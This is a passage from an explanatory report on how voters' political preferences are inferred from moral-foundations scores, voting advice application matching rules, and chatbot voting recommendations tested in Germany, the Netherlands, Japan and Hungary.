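Moral foundations theory treats moral intuitions as a source of political views. Kevin Smith and colleagues challenged this in *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (2017). They found that people's moral scores changed considerably over time and that these changes did little to explain changes in political attitudes. They also found little sign that the scores were heritable.

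Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019), in *Ideology Justifies Morality*, then tested whether morals shape ideology and whether ideology shapes morals. They used two panel studies, which question the same people more than once, and a national survey. If one shapes the other, a person's score on the first should help predict their later score on the second. According to Penn State's *Political affiliation may help drive and shape persons morals*, a summary from Hatemi's university, morals did not predict ideology, while ideology was two or three times better at predicting morals. *Moral "foundations" as the product of motivated social cognition* interprets these results as evidence that people adjust their moral judgments to fit their politics.

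Peter Hatemi himself cautioned that prediction does not prove causation. Measurement noise also weakens the causal reading. The moral scores were less stable than the political attitudes, and a noisy measure predicts poorly even when the trait behind it is a cause. If Ana's weak concern for purity had shaped her politics, an unreliable purity score would hide much of the effect. This is a better defense of the theory than of the profile, because the adviser has only the unreliable score.

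Other evidence is more favorable to the theory. Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *The Advent of the COVID-19 Epidemic Did Not Affect Americans' Endorsement*, measured the foundations of 237 Americans before and after the pandemic began and found no systematic change, though individuals may have moved in opposite directions without changing the average. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* reports an experiment on nine moral issues in which arguments a few sentences long changed opinions by about five points when they appealed to foundations the reader supported. So moral concerns can influence views on an issue, but this doesn't show that they produce a person's whole ideology.

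An adviser can use a correlation to guess a missing answer whichever way the causation runs. But if a person's politics shapes their scores, the profile is partly an indirect record of their party. That makes it less useful for its main purpose, which is to supply reasons that carry over to new issues.

### Comparing scores across groups

The same score can mean different things in different groups. In a country where nearly everyone says they are proud of its history, strong agreement with "I am proud of my country's history" is weak evidence of how much a particular person values loyalty. Researchers therefore check whether the items relate to each foundation in the same way in each group, and whether people from different groups who care equally about a foundation give the same answers.

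The original questionnaire has often failed these checks. Atari and colleagues cite a study of 27 countries in which a short version did not support meaningful comparisons, and their own earlier work showing that raw scores from Iran and the United States are not comparable. Even within a single population, researchers have struggled to confirm that the answers fall into five distinct groups. *Remapping the foundations of morality* found that existing statistical models of the questionnaire fit poorly, but proposed a better one that held up in several large samples.

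Some evidence also supports using the questionnaire across countries. Graham and colleagues found that the items worked similarly in the United States, Britain and a mixed group of other countries. Another study found that the short version's five-part structure held in both Western and non-Western societies. The revised version should work better across countries, because its developers tested the statements in local languages from the start instead of translating a finished American questionnaire.

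Ana's adviser uses patterns found in other people to infer her positions on issues from her scores. Although it doesn't need to compare her with anyone in Iran, those patterns may still be wrong for her. For example, a low purity score may go with liberal views in most of the text a language model learned from, but not among people like Ana.

### Moral answers given to twelve models

In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how language models make this inference from moral answers instead of demographic descriptions, which they regard as only proxies for the values behind political choices. They reduced the original questionnaire's 0-to-5 scale to two options, such as agree and disagree. For each foundation, they wrote one prompt that endorsed all six items and another that rejected all six.

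After reading a prompt, the model responded to the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian), each running from −10 to +10. Subtracting the "reject" position from the "endorse" position shows how far the foundation moves the model. Yuan and colleagues tested nine small open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

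They also varied the model's role. In the first-person version, the prompt presented the moral answers as the model's own and asked for its opinion. In the third-person version, the model predicted how a person with those answers would respond. In the strategist version, it chose the position that would best help a party attract such a voter. The average shifts are listed below, with the economic axis first (negative means left) and the social axis second (negative means libertarian).

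| Foundation | First person | Third person | Strategist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.8, −3.7 | −5.9, −4.9 | −7.4, −5.3 |
| Fairness | −6.5, −3.9 | −6.4, −4.8 | −8.4, −5.6 |
| Loyalty | +1.8, +5.4 | +1.8, +6.6 | +1.9, +8.3 |
| Authority | +2.9, +6.8 | +2.8, +7.5 | +3.6, +9.3 |
| Purity | +0.6, +4.8 | 0.0, +5.3 | +1.2, +7.1 |

The shifts were large and in the directions moral foundations theory would predict. They were even larger in the strategist role, where changing the profile from rejecting to endorsing authority moved ten of the 12 models across the midpoint of the social axis, compared with eight in the third-person role. An adviser should therefore probably ask what Ana would think of a proposal rather than what would appeal to someone like her.

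The effect also depended on the model. In a separate comparison of four Qwen models, the care foundation moved them an average of 11.5 points to the left in the third-person role, about twice the average for the 12 models. Two chatbots given the same profile could therefore place the voter quite differently.

Real profiles would probably produce much smaller shifts. A person who rejects all six care items thinks that cruelty and emotional suffering have no bearing on right and wrong, and very few voters think that. In the first-person role, models given a profile that endorsed care were on the libertarian left, where most of the models already were without any moral prompt, while models given a profile that rejected care ended up near the center. Much of the measured effect of care therefore probably comes from the rejecting profile.

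Some of the shift on the social axis also comes from overlap between the two questionnaires. The moral items include "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue", and the political test includes "Sex outside marriage is usually immoral". A model that has read an answer to the first hardly needs to infer anything to answer the second. There are similar pairs on gender roles, national pride and discipline for children. The test has no proposition on the minimum wage, transit housing or police funding, so it can't show whether the models would predict Ana's views on these issues correctly.

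Each prompt also covered only one foundation, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would combine Ana's high care score with her fairly high authority score, which pull in opposite directions on the social axis.

Yuan and colleagues compared the models with 100 people from Britain and the United States, but only for utilitarianism, which judges acts by overall well-being, and deontology, which judges them by rules and duties, not for any of the five moral foundations. People who mostly endorsed utilitarian choices were 0.8 points further right and 1.9 points more authoritarian than those who mostly rejected them, while the models' third-person shifts were 2.8 on both axes. The models came much closer for deontology, with shifts of −1.1 and −1.5, compared with −1.3 and −1.5 for people. Some exaggeration is unsurprising, because the models read unanimous answers, while people were grouped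 by the majority of their answers.

### Six weights for a simulated public

A moral profile can also help choose between specific answers, as in Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*. In this system an AI drafts several responses to a question, and a "jury" of small models, each standing for one person, votes on which to give. The six foundations of the revised questionnaire describe both the responses and the jurors. Each response has a rating from −2 (strongly opposes) to +2 (strongly upholds) on each foundation, and each juror has six weights for how much these ratings matter to them. The juror's score for a response is:

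R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w₆φ₆

where w is the juror's weight on a foundation and φ is the response's rating.

One question asks whether the state should redistribute wealth. A response arguing that people deserve to keep what they earn is rated −2 on equality, +2 on proportionality and 0 on the rest. A response arguing for shared dignity is rated +0.5 on care and +2 on equality. Freedman's typical 21st-century progressive has weights of 1.2 on care, 1.2 on equality and 0.2 on proportionality, which give the first response a score of −2.0 and the second +3.0. A typical 20th-century traditionalist has weights of 0.8 on care, −0.2 on equality and 0.8 on proportionality, which give scores of +2.0 and 0. The model converts the gap between the two scores into a probability, so the progressive would choose the second response 99% of the time and the traditionalist would choose the first 88% of the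 time.

Allowing negative weights is an advantage over the questionnaire. Someone who never thinks about purity and someone who dislikes appeals to it can both get the lowest purity score, but a weight of zero fits the first person and a negative weight fits the second.

The system can estimate a juror's weights from a small number of choices. In an example with 20 comparisons per juror and a few dozen calibration responses, the estimated weights came close to the true ones. Across the three centuries that Freedman simulated, the estimated weights ranked 86% to 91% of response pairs in the same order as the true weights.

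However, these jurors were simulated. Freedman set the typical weights for the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries by hand and drew individuals around them. The test therefore shows that the method can recover six weights from people who choose by six weights, but not whether six weights describe an actual voter or whether people in the 16th century valued purity as much as Freedman assumed. Freedman acknowledges that the foundations have support across present-day populations but not across time. Real choices would also reflect the idiosyncratic views that Lauderdale and colleagues found to be common.

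The system keeps up with changing values by recruiting new people and dropping the longest-serving jurors. If the population's values move by at most δ per round and the jury covers the last ω rounds, outdated jurors add at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the jury's error. The system tracks changes in the population but doesn't update individual jurors, so Ana's weights would stay the same until she left the jury.

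### What the profile leaves out

Moral scores don't include a person's factual beliefs. Two hypothetical voters, Grace and Luis, give identical answers to every item on the questionnaire. Both score high on care and judge a higher minimum wage by its effect on low-paid workers. Their town has 1,000 such workers. Each would gain $4,000 a year from the increase if they kept their job, and lose $25,000 if they didn't.

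| | Grace | Luis |
|---|---|---|
| Expected job losses | 20 | 200 |
| Gain for workers who keep their jobs | $3.92 million | $3.2 million |
| Loss for workers who lose their jobs | $0.5 million | $5 million |
| Net effect | +$3.42 million | −$1.8 million |
| Vote | Yes | No |

They would disagree if one expected fewer than about 138 job losses and the other expected more. An adviser given only their identical moral profiles has to recommend the same vote to both, so it will be wrong about one of them. It could tell them apart by asking a single question about jobs, but not by asking more moral questions.

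Differences in factual belief can appear in the profile as moral differences. One of Freedman's sample responses, rated −1 on care, opposes redistribution on the grounds that relief for the poor leads to overpopulation and then to wider misery. Someone who believed this prediction might oppose relief because they cared about suffering, but their high weight on care would count against the response in the formula.

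The scores also don't show which issues matter most to Ana. They measure how much a moral concern, such as care, matters to her in general. Wages, abortion and health care all involve protecting people from harm, so a high care score doesn't show which of them would decide her choice of candidate.

A loyalty score also doesn't identify which group a person is loyal to. The original items cover country, family and team. A union organizer and a career soldier could both score 4, yet disagree about a bill to limit strikes at a military shipyard. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* reports that the influence of ideology on people's moral values depends on the group in question. For the shipyard bill, an adviser would need to know whether the person is loyal to the union or to the armed forces.

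## Issue positions: how voting advice applications match voters to parties

Voting advice applications ask people about policies directly, so an adviser doesn't have to infer someone's view on strikes from a loyalty score. Garzia, Marschall and colleagues (2026) report in *Voting Advice Applications* that such tools have appeared in more than 80 countries. The Dutch StemWijzer grew from 6,500 users in its first online edition in 1998 to over nine million in 2023, and Germany's Wahl-O-Mat was used about 26 million times before the 2025 federal election. Knudsen, Høst-Madsen and colleagues (2026) report in *Hidden Distances* that 62% of eligible voters in Denmark used one of these tools before the 2022 election, and that 45% of users said they followed the advice.

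### Choosing the statements and placing the parties

StemWijzer's editors start work several months before an election. For the 2024 European election, according to StemWijzer's *Frequently asked questions*, they drew up 60 to 70 statements from party platforms, voter surveys and the news. They sent these to the parties and kept 30, giving priority to statements on which the parties clearly disagreed. According to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, 10 to 25 young people write Wahl-O-Mat's 38 statements with the help of experts.

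The Swiss tool Smartvote has a longer questionnaire, with 75 questions for the 2019 federal election. Its team collected over 1,500 proposals and reduced them to this set, according to *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues, 2025). Sixty questions concern specific policies (such as raising the retirement age), seven concern broad principles, and eight ask whether the government should spend more or less in a particular area.

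Dropping statements on which the parties agree is sensible, because those statements can't help anyone choose. But a match percentage then covers only disputed issues, so a voter with a 50% match with a party might agree with it on most of what the government does.

The parties then state their own positions. On StemWijzer, they choose "agree", "disagree" or "neither" and explain why. ProDemos, the foundation that runs the site, checks these answers against the party's platform and raises any inconsistencies with the party. Smartvote recommends individual candidates as well as lists, so candidates fill in the questionnaire themselves. About 85% did so in 2019 and 2023.

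Voters on StemWijzer have the same three options as the parties. At the end they can mark statements as especially important, which doubles the points for those statements. The editors left out "strongly agree" because they think people vote for or against a proposal, and a scale of strength would make them answer both what they think and how much it matters at once. This keeps salience separate from position, but it treats Ana's +2 on wages and her +1 on housing as the same answer.

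Smartvote's policy questions have four options (yes, rather yes, rather no, no), and voters can halve or double the weight of each question. The Danish Kandidattest, which also recommends individual candidates, doubles the weight of an issue if the voter marks it as important and triples it if the candidate has marked it too. Including the candidate's priorities seems useful, because a candidate who shares Ana's view on wages may not plan to do anything about them.

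### From answers to a ranking

To rank the parties, the tool needs a rule for turning two lists of answers into one number. Call the voter's answer to statement i vᵢ, the party's answer pᵢ, and the weight of the statement wᵢ. The two most common distances are:

City-block distance = Σ wᵢ |vᵢ − pᵢ|

Euclidean distance = √( Σ wᵢ (vᵢ − pᵢ)² )

If every weight is 1, all statements count equally. If the weights come from the voter's own priorities, these are salience-weighted distances.

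Suppose three made-up parties respond to Ana's six statements:

| Statement | Ana | Party A | Party B | Party C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | +2 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Cut immigration | +2 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Build more housing near transit | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ban abortion after 12 weeks | −2 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Increase police funding | +1 | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Tax carbon | −1 | +1 | −2 | 0 |

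The city-block distance adds up the gaps. Party A agrees exactly with Ana on wages, housing and abortion, but is 4 points away on immigration, 2 on police funding and 2 on the carbon tax, for a total of 8. Party B's total is 11 and Party C's is 9, so Party A is her best match.

The Euclidean distance squares each gap before adding. The square root at the end doesn't affect the ranking, so we can compare the squared totals, which are 24 for Party A, 35 for Party B and 15 for Party C. Party C is now the closest match. Squaring makes one gap of 4 count as much as four gaps of 2, so immigration alone accounts for 16 of Party A's 24 points. Party C's neutral answers are never more than 2 points from Ana's, because neutral is the midpoint of the scale.

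Whether Party C is a good choice for her depends on what its zeros mean. Rosema and Louwerse (2016), in *Response Scales in Voting Advice Applications*, illustrate this with a new road. If each point on the scale stands for a different plan, a voter should want the party closest to her own position. But if the only options are to build the road or not, the points show how strongly people feel, and a neutral party offers nothing to either side. "Directional" theories of voting take the second view and multiply the voter's answer to each statement by the party's, instead of subtracting one from the other. This gives Party A a score of 3 and the other two parties 0.

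StemWijzer counts identical answers. Wahl-O-Mat gives two points for an identical answer, one if only the voter or only the party is neutral, and none for opposite answers, according to *Rechenmodell* (2022), the calculation model of Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb). This scoring is equivalent to city-block distance on a three-point scale. The last two rows below are based on everyone's answers reduced to agree, neutral and disagree.

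| Rule | Party A | Party B | Party C | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City-block distance (lower is better) | 8 | 11 | 9 | A |
| Squared distance (lower is better) | 24 | 35 | 15 | C |
| Directional score (higher is better) | 3 | 0 | 0 | A |
| StemWijzer points (higher is better) | 3 | 3 | 0 | A and B tie |
| Wahl-O-Mat points (higher is better) | 6 | 7 | 6 | B |

So each party can be Ana's best match even though nobody's views have changed.

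### Adding Ana's priorities

Ana put wages first in her own description. Counting wages three times gives city-block distances of 8, 19 and 13, and Party A wins easily. If she had put immigration first, counting it three times would give distances of 16, 11 and 13, and Party B would win, although it is as far as possible from her on wages and abortion.

The result also depends on the exact weight given to immigration. Party A wins with any weight below 1.5, Party C wins between 1.5 and 2, and Party B wins above 2. At exactly 2, the usual weight for an important issue, Parties B and C tie. Ana could tell an adviser that immigration matters most to her, but she probably couldn't say whether it matters 1.8 or 2.2 times as much as housing.

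Applying the weight before or after squaring can also change the result. Smartvote's Euclidean formula, as Berdoz and colleagues give it, multiplied the gap by the weight before squaring, so doubling the weight quadrupled the squared gap. With a triple weight on immigration, that version gives Parties A, B and C squared totals of 152, 35 and 47, and Party B wins. Multiplying after squaring, as in the formula above, gives 56, 35 and 23, and Party C wins.

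Berdoz and colleagues suggest letting voters mark an issue as a deal-breaker instead, which would rule out every candidate who answered it differently from them. A deal-breaker on abortion would leave Ana with Party A, and one on immigration would leave her with Party B. This is easier to understand than a numerical weight. But several deal-breakers could easily rule out everyone, so the tool might have to rank candidates by how many deal-breakers they violate.

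### How often real advice changes

Ana's example was designed to be sensitive to the matching rule, but the choice of rule also matters for many real voters. In *The design effects of voting advice applications*, Louwerse and Rosema (2014) recalculated the advice for StemWijzer users and found that a majority would have received different advice under another spatial model.

The number of answer options has a similar effect. Rosema and Louwerse used data from 7,318 people in three Dutch cities who had answered on a slider from 0 to 100. They converted voters' and parties' answers to shorter scales and recalculated the matches using Euclidean distance. The best match stayed the same for 73% of users on a five-point scale, 64% on a three-point scale and 49% on a two-point scale.

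The full ranking was more stable than the top place. On the five-point scale, parties' scores correlated at 0.95 with the originals, so many of the changes at the top were probably swaps between nearly tied parties. On the two-point scale, the correlation was only 0.61. Rosema and Louwerse conclude that these tools should present a list of preferences instead of focusing on one best match. They also caution that very long scales can add noise, because few people can reliably tell a 63 from a 67.

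Berdoz and colleagues tested several matching rules on the answers of about 486,000 Smartvote users and 5,000 candidates from the 2023 Swiss election. For each rule, they calculated the share of the most prominent recommendations that went to each party's candidates. They also checked how often a voter's top-ranked list belonged to the voter's stated favorite party.

| Rule | Social Democrats | The Centre | Swiss People's Party | Top list from favorite party |
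|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 14.8% | 21.9% | 6.4% | 41.0% |
| City-block distance | 16.7% | 19.7% | 7.3% | 41.8% |
| Identical answers | 18.8% | 16.1% | 8.3% | 35.7% |
| Smartvote's rule until 2010 | 21.8% | 13.1% | 9.0% | 37.9% |

The Centre did best under Euclidean distance for the same reason as Party C in Ana's example. Smartvote's old rule gave a bonus when voter and candidate held the same strong view, which helped parties further from the middle. The first two rules distributed recommendations differently but found people's favorite party about equally well, so we can't use that test to decide which of them is fairer.

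The 41.8% accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. The Social Democrats were the favorite party of 27.6% of users, so a tool that always recommended them would have been right 27.6% of the time. By the formula used earlier for an adviser's gain, the gain here is (0.418 − 0.276) / (1 − 0.276), or about 0.2, which means about a fifth fewer errors than this baseline. This isn't quite a measure of fidelity, because people may have a favorite party without knowing its positions, and these tools are partly meant to correct that.

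Euclidean distance also gives parties an incentive to soften their answers. In a simulation, Berdoz and colleagues had all of a party's candidates soften every strong answer, for example from "yes" to "rather yes". This roughly tripled the party's recommendations on average under Euclidean distance, but raised them by 46% under city-block distance. They recommended that Smartvote replace its Euclidean rule. Smartvote used that rule until 2025 and now uses city-block distance, according to its *Voting recommendation*.

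City-block distance still depends on the number assigned to each answer. Most tools assume that "strongly agree" is as far from "agree" as "agree" is from neutral, but nobody has shown that voters see the options this way. Knudsen and colleagues tested how much this assumption matters on the Kandidattest, using the answers of 858 candidates in the 2026 Danish election. The tool keeps no voter data, so they simulated voters by copying candidates' answers and randomly changing some of them. Doubling the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree" changed the top candidate for 37.7% of the simulated voters and the top party for 21.9%.

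They estimate that the spacing could shift between 4 and 13 of the 175 seats elected in Denmark, but call this a loose upper bound. They also counted a new tie for first place as a switch, so some of the switches are minor. Copying candidates probably produces too few voters like Ana. In the Swiss data, three dimensions captured more than half of the variation in candidates' answers but only about 30% of the variation in voters' answers.

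The weights had a smaller effect in Switzerland. When Berdoz and colleagues replaced Smartvote's weights of one half and two with one tenth and ten, parties' shares of recommendations changed by at most about 15% among voters who had weighted at least one question.

The choice of statements can matter more than any of this. Berdoz and colleagues could raise a party's recommendations by up to 261% by picking the questions that most favored it. In the canton of St. Gallen, the 12 most favorable questions raised the Green Party's recommendations by 120%. A list can also favor a party by accident, for example when several questions on closely related topics give those topics extra weight. If Ana's questionnaire had a second statement on immigration, and she and the parties answered it as they did the first, the effect would be the same as doubling the first statement's weight. Removing the abortion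 statement would change her city-block distances to 8, 7 and 7, and Party A would drop from first place to last.

### Choosing the next question

Answering 75 questions takes time, and not everyone finishes. An adaptive questionnaire uses a person's earlier answers to choose the next question. Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, describe a trade-off between how much information a voting advice application asks for and how accurate its advice is.

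StemWijzer offers a simple form of adaptive questioning called a "shootout". If the top parties' scores are less than 5% apart, the user can respond to three to five extra statements on which those parties differ. The University of Zurich's *Adaptive political questionnaires for voting advice applications* describes a more ambitious method that Fynn Bachmann and Abraham Bernstein worked on with Smartvote. It aims to give the best possible advice however many questions the user answers.

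An adaptive method typically estimates the voter's position from the answers so far, predicts the remaining answers, and asks the question that would most improve the match. It then updates the estimate and repeats. Suppose Ana has answered only the statements on wages and immigration, and all three parties are 4 points away from her. The next question should be about abortion, where the parties are far apart, rather than housing, where they are within a point of each other. Her answer on abortion leaves Party A closest at 4 points, with the other two at 8 and 6.

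Stopping early can leave parties tied, though. If the tool went on to ask about police funding and the carbon tax and then stopped, Parties A and C would be tied at 8. The housing question, which had seemed the least useful, breaks the tie.

The tool can use its prediction for an unanswered question instead of ignoring the question. This works well if constraint is high. But a system that had learned from candidates' answers might predict from Ana's views on wages and abortion that she opposes cutting immigration, and never ask her. It would then recommend Party A with too much confidence. A system that had learned from voters' answers should be less sure and so have good reason to ask, since Lauderdale and colleagues found that people's other positions predicted almost nothing about their views on immigration.

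Bachmann and colleagues have also developed a way to estimate how likely the recommended candidates are to stay the same if the voter completes the questionnaire. Garzia and colleagues report that it outperformed simpler rules of thumb in simulations. Such an estimate could help people decide when to stop answering, but it doesn't measure whether the full questionnaire would have given good advice.

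### Reasons, conditions and missing issues

Ana opposes a carbon tax because she has to drive to work, but her vector doesn't include that reason. A party that opposes the tax because it would rather ban gasoline cars could also answer −1. The rule would then record perfect agreement, even though the ban would be worse for Ana. bpb acknowledges that parties can give the same Wahl-O-Mat answer for very different reasons. It publishes each party's explanations so that voters can compare them, but the explanations don't affect the score.

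Conditional support is also hard to express as a number. StemWijzer advises users who agree with a statement only conditionally to read the parties' explanations, or perhaps answer "no opinion". Vox Pop Labs, which makes the similar tool Wahl-Navi, codes a party that supports a proposal with conditions as "agree" instead of "strongly agree". A +1 can therefore mean either lukewarm support or firm support with a condition. If Ana's +1 on housing means "yes, if a fifth of the apartments are affordable", a party that is also coded +1 but wants no such requirement would still match her exactly.

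Separate statements also don't show what a person would give up to get what they want. A voter can ask for more spending in all eight of Smartvote's budget areas without saying how to pay for it. Some surveys build the trade-off into the question. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), which tests a chatbot in place of the matching rule, uses a German survey that asks people to choose between lower taxes with fewer social services and higher taxes with more. But no short list of questions can cover every trade-off between issues, so the distance rule determines the rest. With equal weights, it counts a one-point gap on the minimum wage the same as a one-point gap on the carbon tax, whether or not Ana would accept that exchange.

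The list may also omit topics that party platforms rarely mention, as well as recent events, because StemWijzer's editors begin months in advance. Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025), in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, add that these tools give voters little help in judging whether a candidate is trustworthy. A conventional tool would have no recommendation for Ana on an issue outside the list, such as rent control, while a chatbot with the same six numbers could guess one.

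### A rule that anyone can check

Despite these losses, the matching rule is easier to inspect than a chatbot's judgment. StemWijzer's results page shows every statement on which the voter and each party gave the same answer. bpb says Wahl-O-Mat users can switch their weights on and off to see how the result changes. It also publishes a complete example that anyone can recalculate by hand. In the example, the user skips two of 38 statements and gives seven double weight, so the maximum score is 86 points. The best-matching party gets 54, or 63%. The same answers always produce the same scores, which isn't true of a chatbot.

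Inspection has also exposed problems. Berdoz and colleagues found that Smartvote broke ties between candidates alphabetically by last name, which gave some candidates far more recommendations than a fair method would have. A bias like this would be much harder to find in a language model, because no line of code would show it.

In practice, though, the weights aren't always easy to see. Smartvote listed them on its "About" page but not next to the questions, and the American tool iSideWith doesn't disclose its weights at all. Even when a rule is fully published, voters who don't study it can misread their scores. Smartvote warns in its *Frequently asked questions* that a 70% match doesn't mean that a candidate gave the same answers as the voter to 70% of the questions. If 0% stands for the greatest possible city-block distance and 100% for identical answers, Party C would be a 62.5% match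 for Ana even though it shares none of her answers.

A tool could make better use of its openness by running several matching rules and showing the user where they give different results. For Ana, it would show all three parties and the weight on immigration at which her best match changes.

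## Chatbots given issue positions: tests in four countries

A chatbot can also pick a party for a user from a list of the user's positions, without using a published formula. Researchers tested this in Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Hungary with profiles that stated the voter's views outright, so the models had less to guess than in an ordinary chat. In all four countries, the models still recommended some parties far too often and others hardly at all.

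### Three issues and 6,022 German voters

Only the German test used real voters. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, the political scientists William John Atkinson and Paul Saproza used post-election survey answers from 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 federal election. Each person had given a position from 1 to 11 on three issues (taxes versus social services, immigration, and climate protection versus economic growth) and rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. The researchers gave these six numbers to Google's Gemini 3 Flash in tables of 20 people and told it to fill in only a party name for each person. They left out age, education and other personal facts.

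For comparison, they worked out which party a conventional voting advice application would pick from the same six numbers. This "expert model" takes the parties' positions from a 2024 survey of political experts and uses city-block distance, weighted by the person's importance ratings.

For just over half of the voters, Gemini chose a party closer to their views on the three issues than the one they had voted for. It chose the same party for just over a third, and a more distant one for just over 12%. When its choice differed from a person's vote, it was closer to their views about four times out of five. Averaged over all voters, Gemini's choice was closer by 7.84 weighted points, equivalent to a party being about 1.6 points closer on one issue of maximum importance.

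Atkinson and Saproza argue that chatbots could help people who tend not to use voting advice applications, whose users are mostly young, highly educated and interested in politics. Their results give this some support, as the gain was 43% larger for the least politically interested voters than for the most interested, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated. But these people would still have to tell a chatbot their positions and priorities, and few would do so on an 11-point scale.

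The gains also measure agreement on only three issues, not how faithfully a person's politics are represented. Someone who voted for the Christian Democrats because of their abortion policy could look badly matched. If Ana took this survey, it would record that she wants less immigration and leans toward growth over climate protection. It would miss her views on the minimum wage and abortion, two of the three she holds most strongly, so she would look like a fairly ordinary right-wing voter.

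Gemini and the expert model chose the same party for 68% of voters. Rosema and Louwerse found that a design choice in a conventional tool, shortening the answer scale, changed the advice about as often, so this much disagreement isn't alarming by itself.

The direction of the disagreements is more worrying. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the sample, while the expert model recommended it to 19% and just under 15% reported voting for it. Gemini recommended the far-left Die Linke to 2%, while the expert model recommended it to 5%. Gemini hardly ever recommended BSW.

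Most of these differences were between parties on the same side of politics. The extra AfD recommendations went overwhelmingly to people whom the expert model had matched with the Christian Democrats or the liberal FDP, while the Social Democrats gained most of Die Linke's matches. The main exception was a sizable group whom the expert model matched with the Social Democrats and Gemini matched with the Christian Democrats.

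BSW combines left-wing economic policies with restrictive views on immigration, so it isn't clearly left-wing or right-wing. The expert model matched some voters with BSW, but Gemini matched a considerable share of them with the AfD. These voters may resemble Ana, who also wants higher wages and less immigration. Of those two aims, the AfD shares only lower immigration with BSW, so its economic policies could be a poor fit for them.

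### Dutch profiles drawn toward two parties

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat before the national election of October 2025. According to Firstpost's *Don’t let AI chatbots tell you how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025), it based its voter profiles on validated Dutch voting tools and compared the chatbots' advice with that of StemWijzer and Kieskompas.

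News reports disagree about the number of profiles. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) gives 200 for each party in parliament, which would make 3,000 for the 15 parties elected in 2023. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives 1,500 in total. With either number, sampling error would change the main result by only a few points.

Chatbots put either PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in 56% of cases. PVV, the far-right party of Geert Wilders, accounted for 30% of first choices and GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats, for 25%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025).

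With an equal number of profiles per party, one of these two parties would be the intended match for 2 profiles in 15, or 13%, if there were 15 parties. Even if the chatbots got all of those right, at least 43% of their answers put one of the two parties ahead of the party the profile represented. For the chatbot that chose one of the two in more than 80% of cases, the figure is at least two-thirds.

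The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release, *AP warns* (2025), reports that four parties (BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK) almost never came first, even when the input exactly matched their views. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that one party on the left "kind of sucked up all the votes in that corner", and one on the right did the same. He suggested that when someone's views lean to one side, a model picks the party that seems a safe choice there and may not distinguish between parties that agree on most issues. Gemini's errors in Germany look similar. This error is particularly bad for voters in the center, because the chatbot has to push them to one side before it can name a party.

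The authority repeated the test before the municipal elections of March 2026 and added Claude to the list. Local parties had won 36% of the vote at the previous municipal elections. Welingelichte Kringen's *Chatbots die stemadvies geven, negeren lokale partijen, klaagt AP* reports that when a chatbot gave a first choice, it was a local party in only 1% of cases. People may choose a local party for reasons other than its positions, but that could hardly explain a gap of this size. The chatbots could barely name any local parties, according to Security.NL's *AP adviseert opnieuw om AI-chatbots niet te gebruiken voor stemadvies*. They still gave advice in all but 7% of requests.

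AI tools built to give voting advice can have the same problem. Local media reported that AI voting aids in several Dutch towns listed parties that didn't exist and included questions about matters outside the council's control. The maker of one, keus.nl, took it offline and called it an interesting experiment that still had too many defects, according to a briefing for the Dutch interior minister, Ministerie van BZK's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026).

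### One answer changed at a time in Japan

Andrew Hall of Stanford University and Sho Miyazaki tested which parts of a profile affect the advice. In the last week of Japan's snap election in early 2026, they created 36,300 synthetic voters who differed in gender, region and stated political views. They asked GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and the older GPT-4o Mini, in Japanese, which party each voter should choose.

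Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, Hall's account of the experiment, reports that changing one policy position moved a party's share of the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing gender or region moved it by 0.5 to 7 points. The models therefore used the stated positions and made little use of the demographic facts, which is reassuring for anyone worried that they fill gaps with stereotypes. StemWijzer's formula would still do better, because it doesn't use where a voter lives.

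With swings this large, one answer can also decide the recommendation. That is reasonable if the voter cares most about that issue, but not if the answer was one of several passing remarks. Each answer would probably matter less in a longer profile.

A chatbot that responds to a voter's positions may still recommend a poor match. The models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party for profiles with left-leaning positions. The party held about 0.9% of lower-house seats, and three others (Centrist Reform, the Social Democratic Party and Reiwa) took broadly similar positions on the issues tested, which included defense spending, an espionage law and amending the constitution. Hall and Miyazaki repeated the basic experiment with the most capable models then available from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Hall reports that a left-leaning voter would probably still get the same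 answer from all four companies' chatbots.

If all four parties are equally close to a voter, a formula would show a four-way tie, which extra questions like those in StemWijzer's "shootout" could break. The chatbots instead named a single party, nearly always the Communist Party. That is not strictly an error, but choosing at random would have given each party about a quarter of these recommendations.

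### Hungarian profiles with a known right answer

Before Hungary's election of April 2026, researchers at the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) built five profiles, one for each party with a national list. Each profile copied its party's positions from Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting advice application. That party therefore agreed with the profile on every statement, which removed most of the doubt about which party was the right match.

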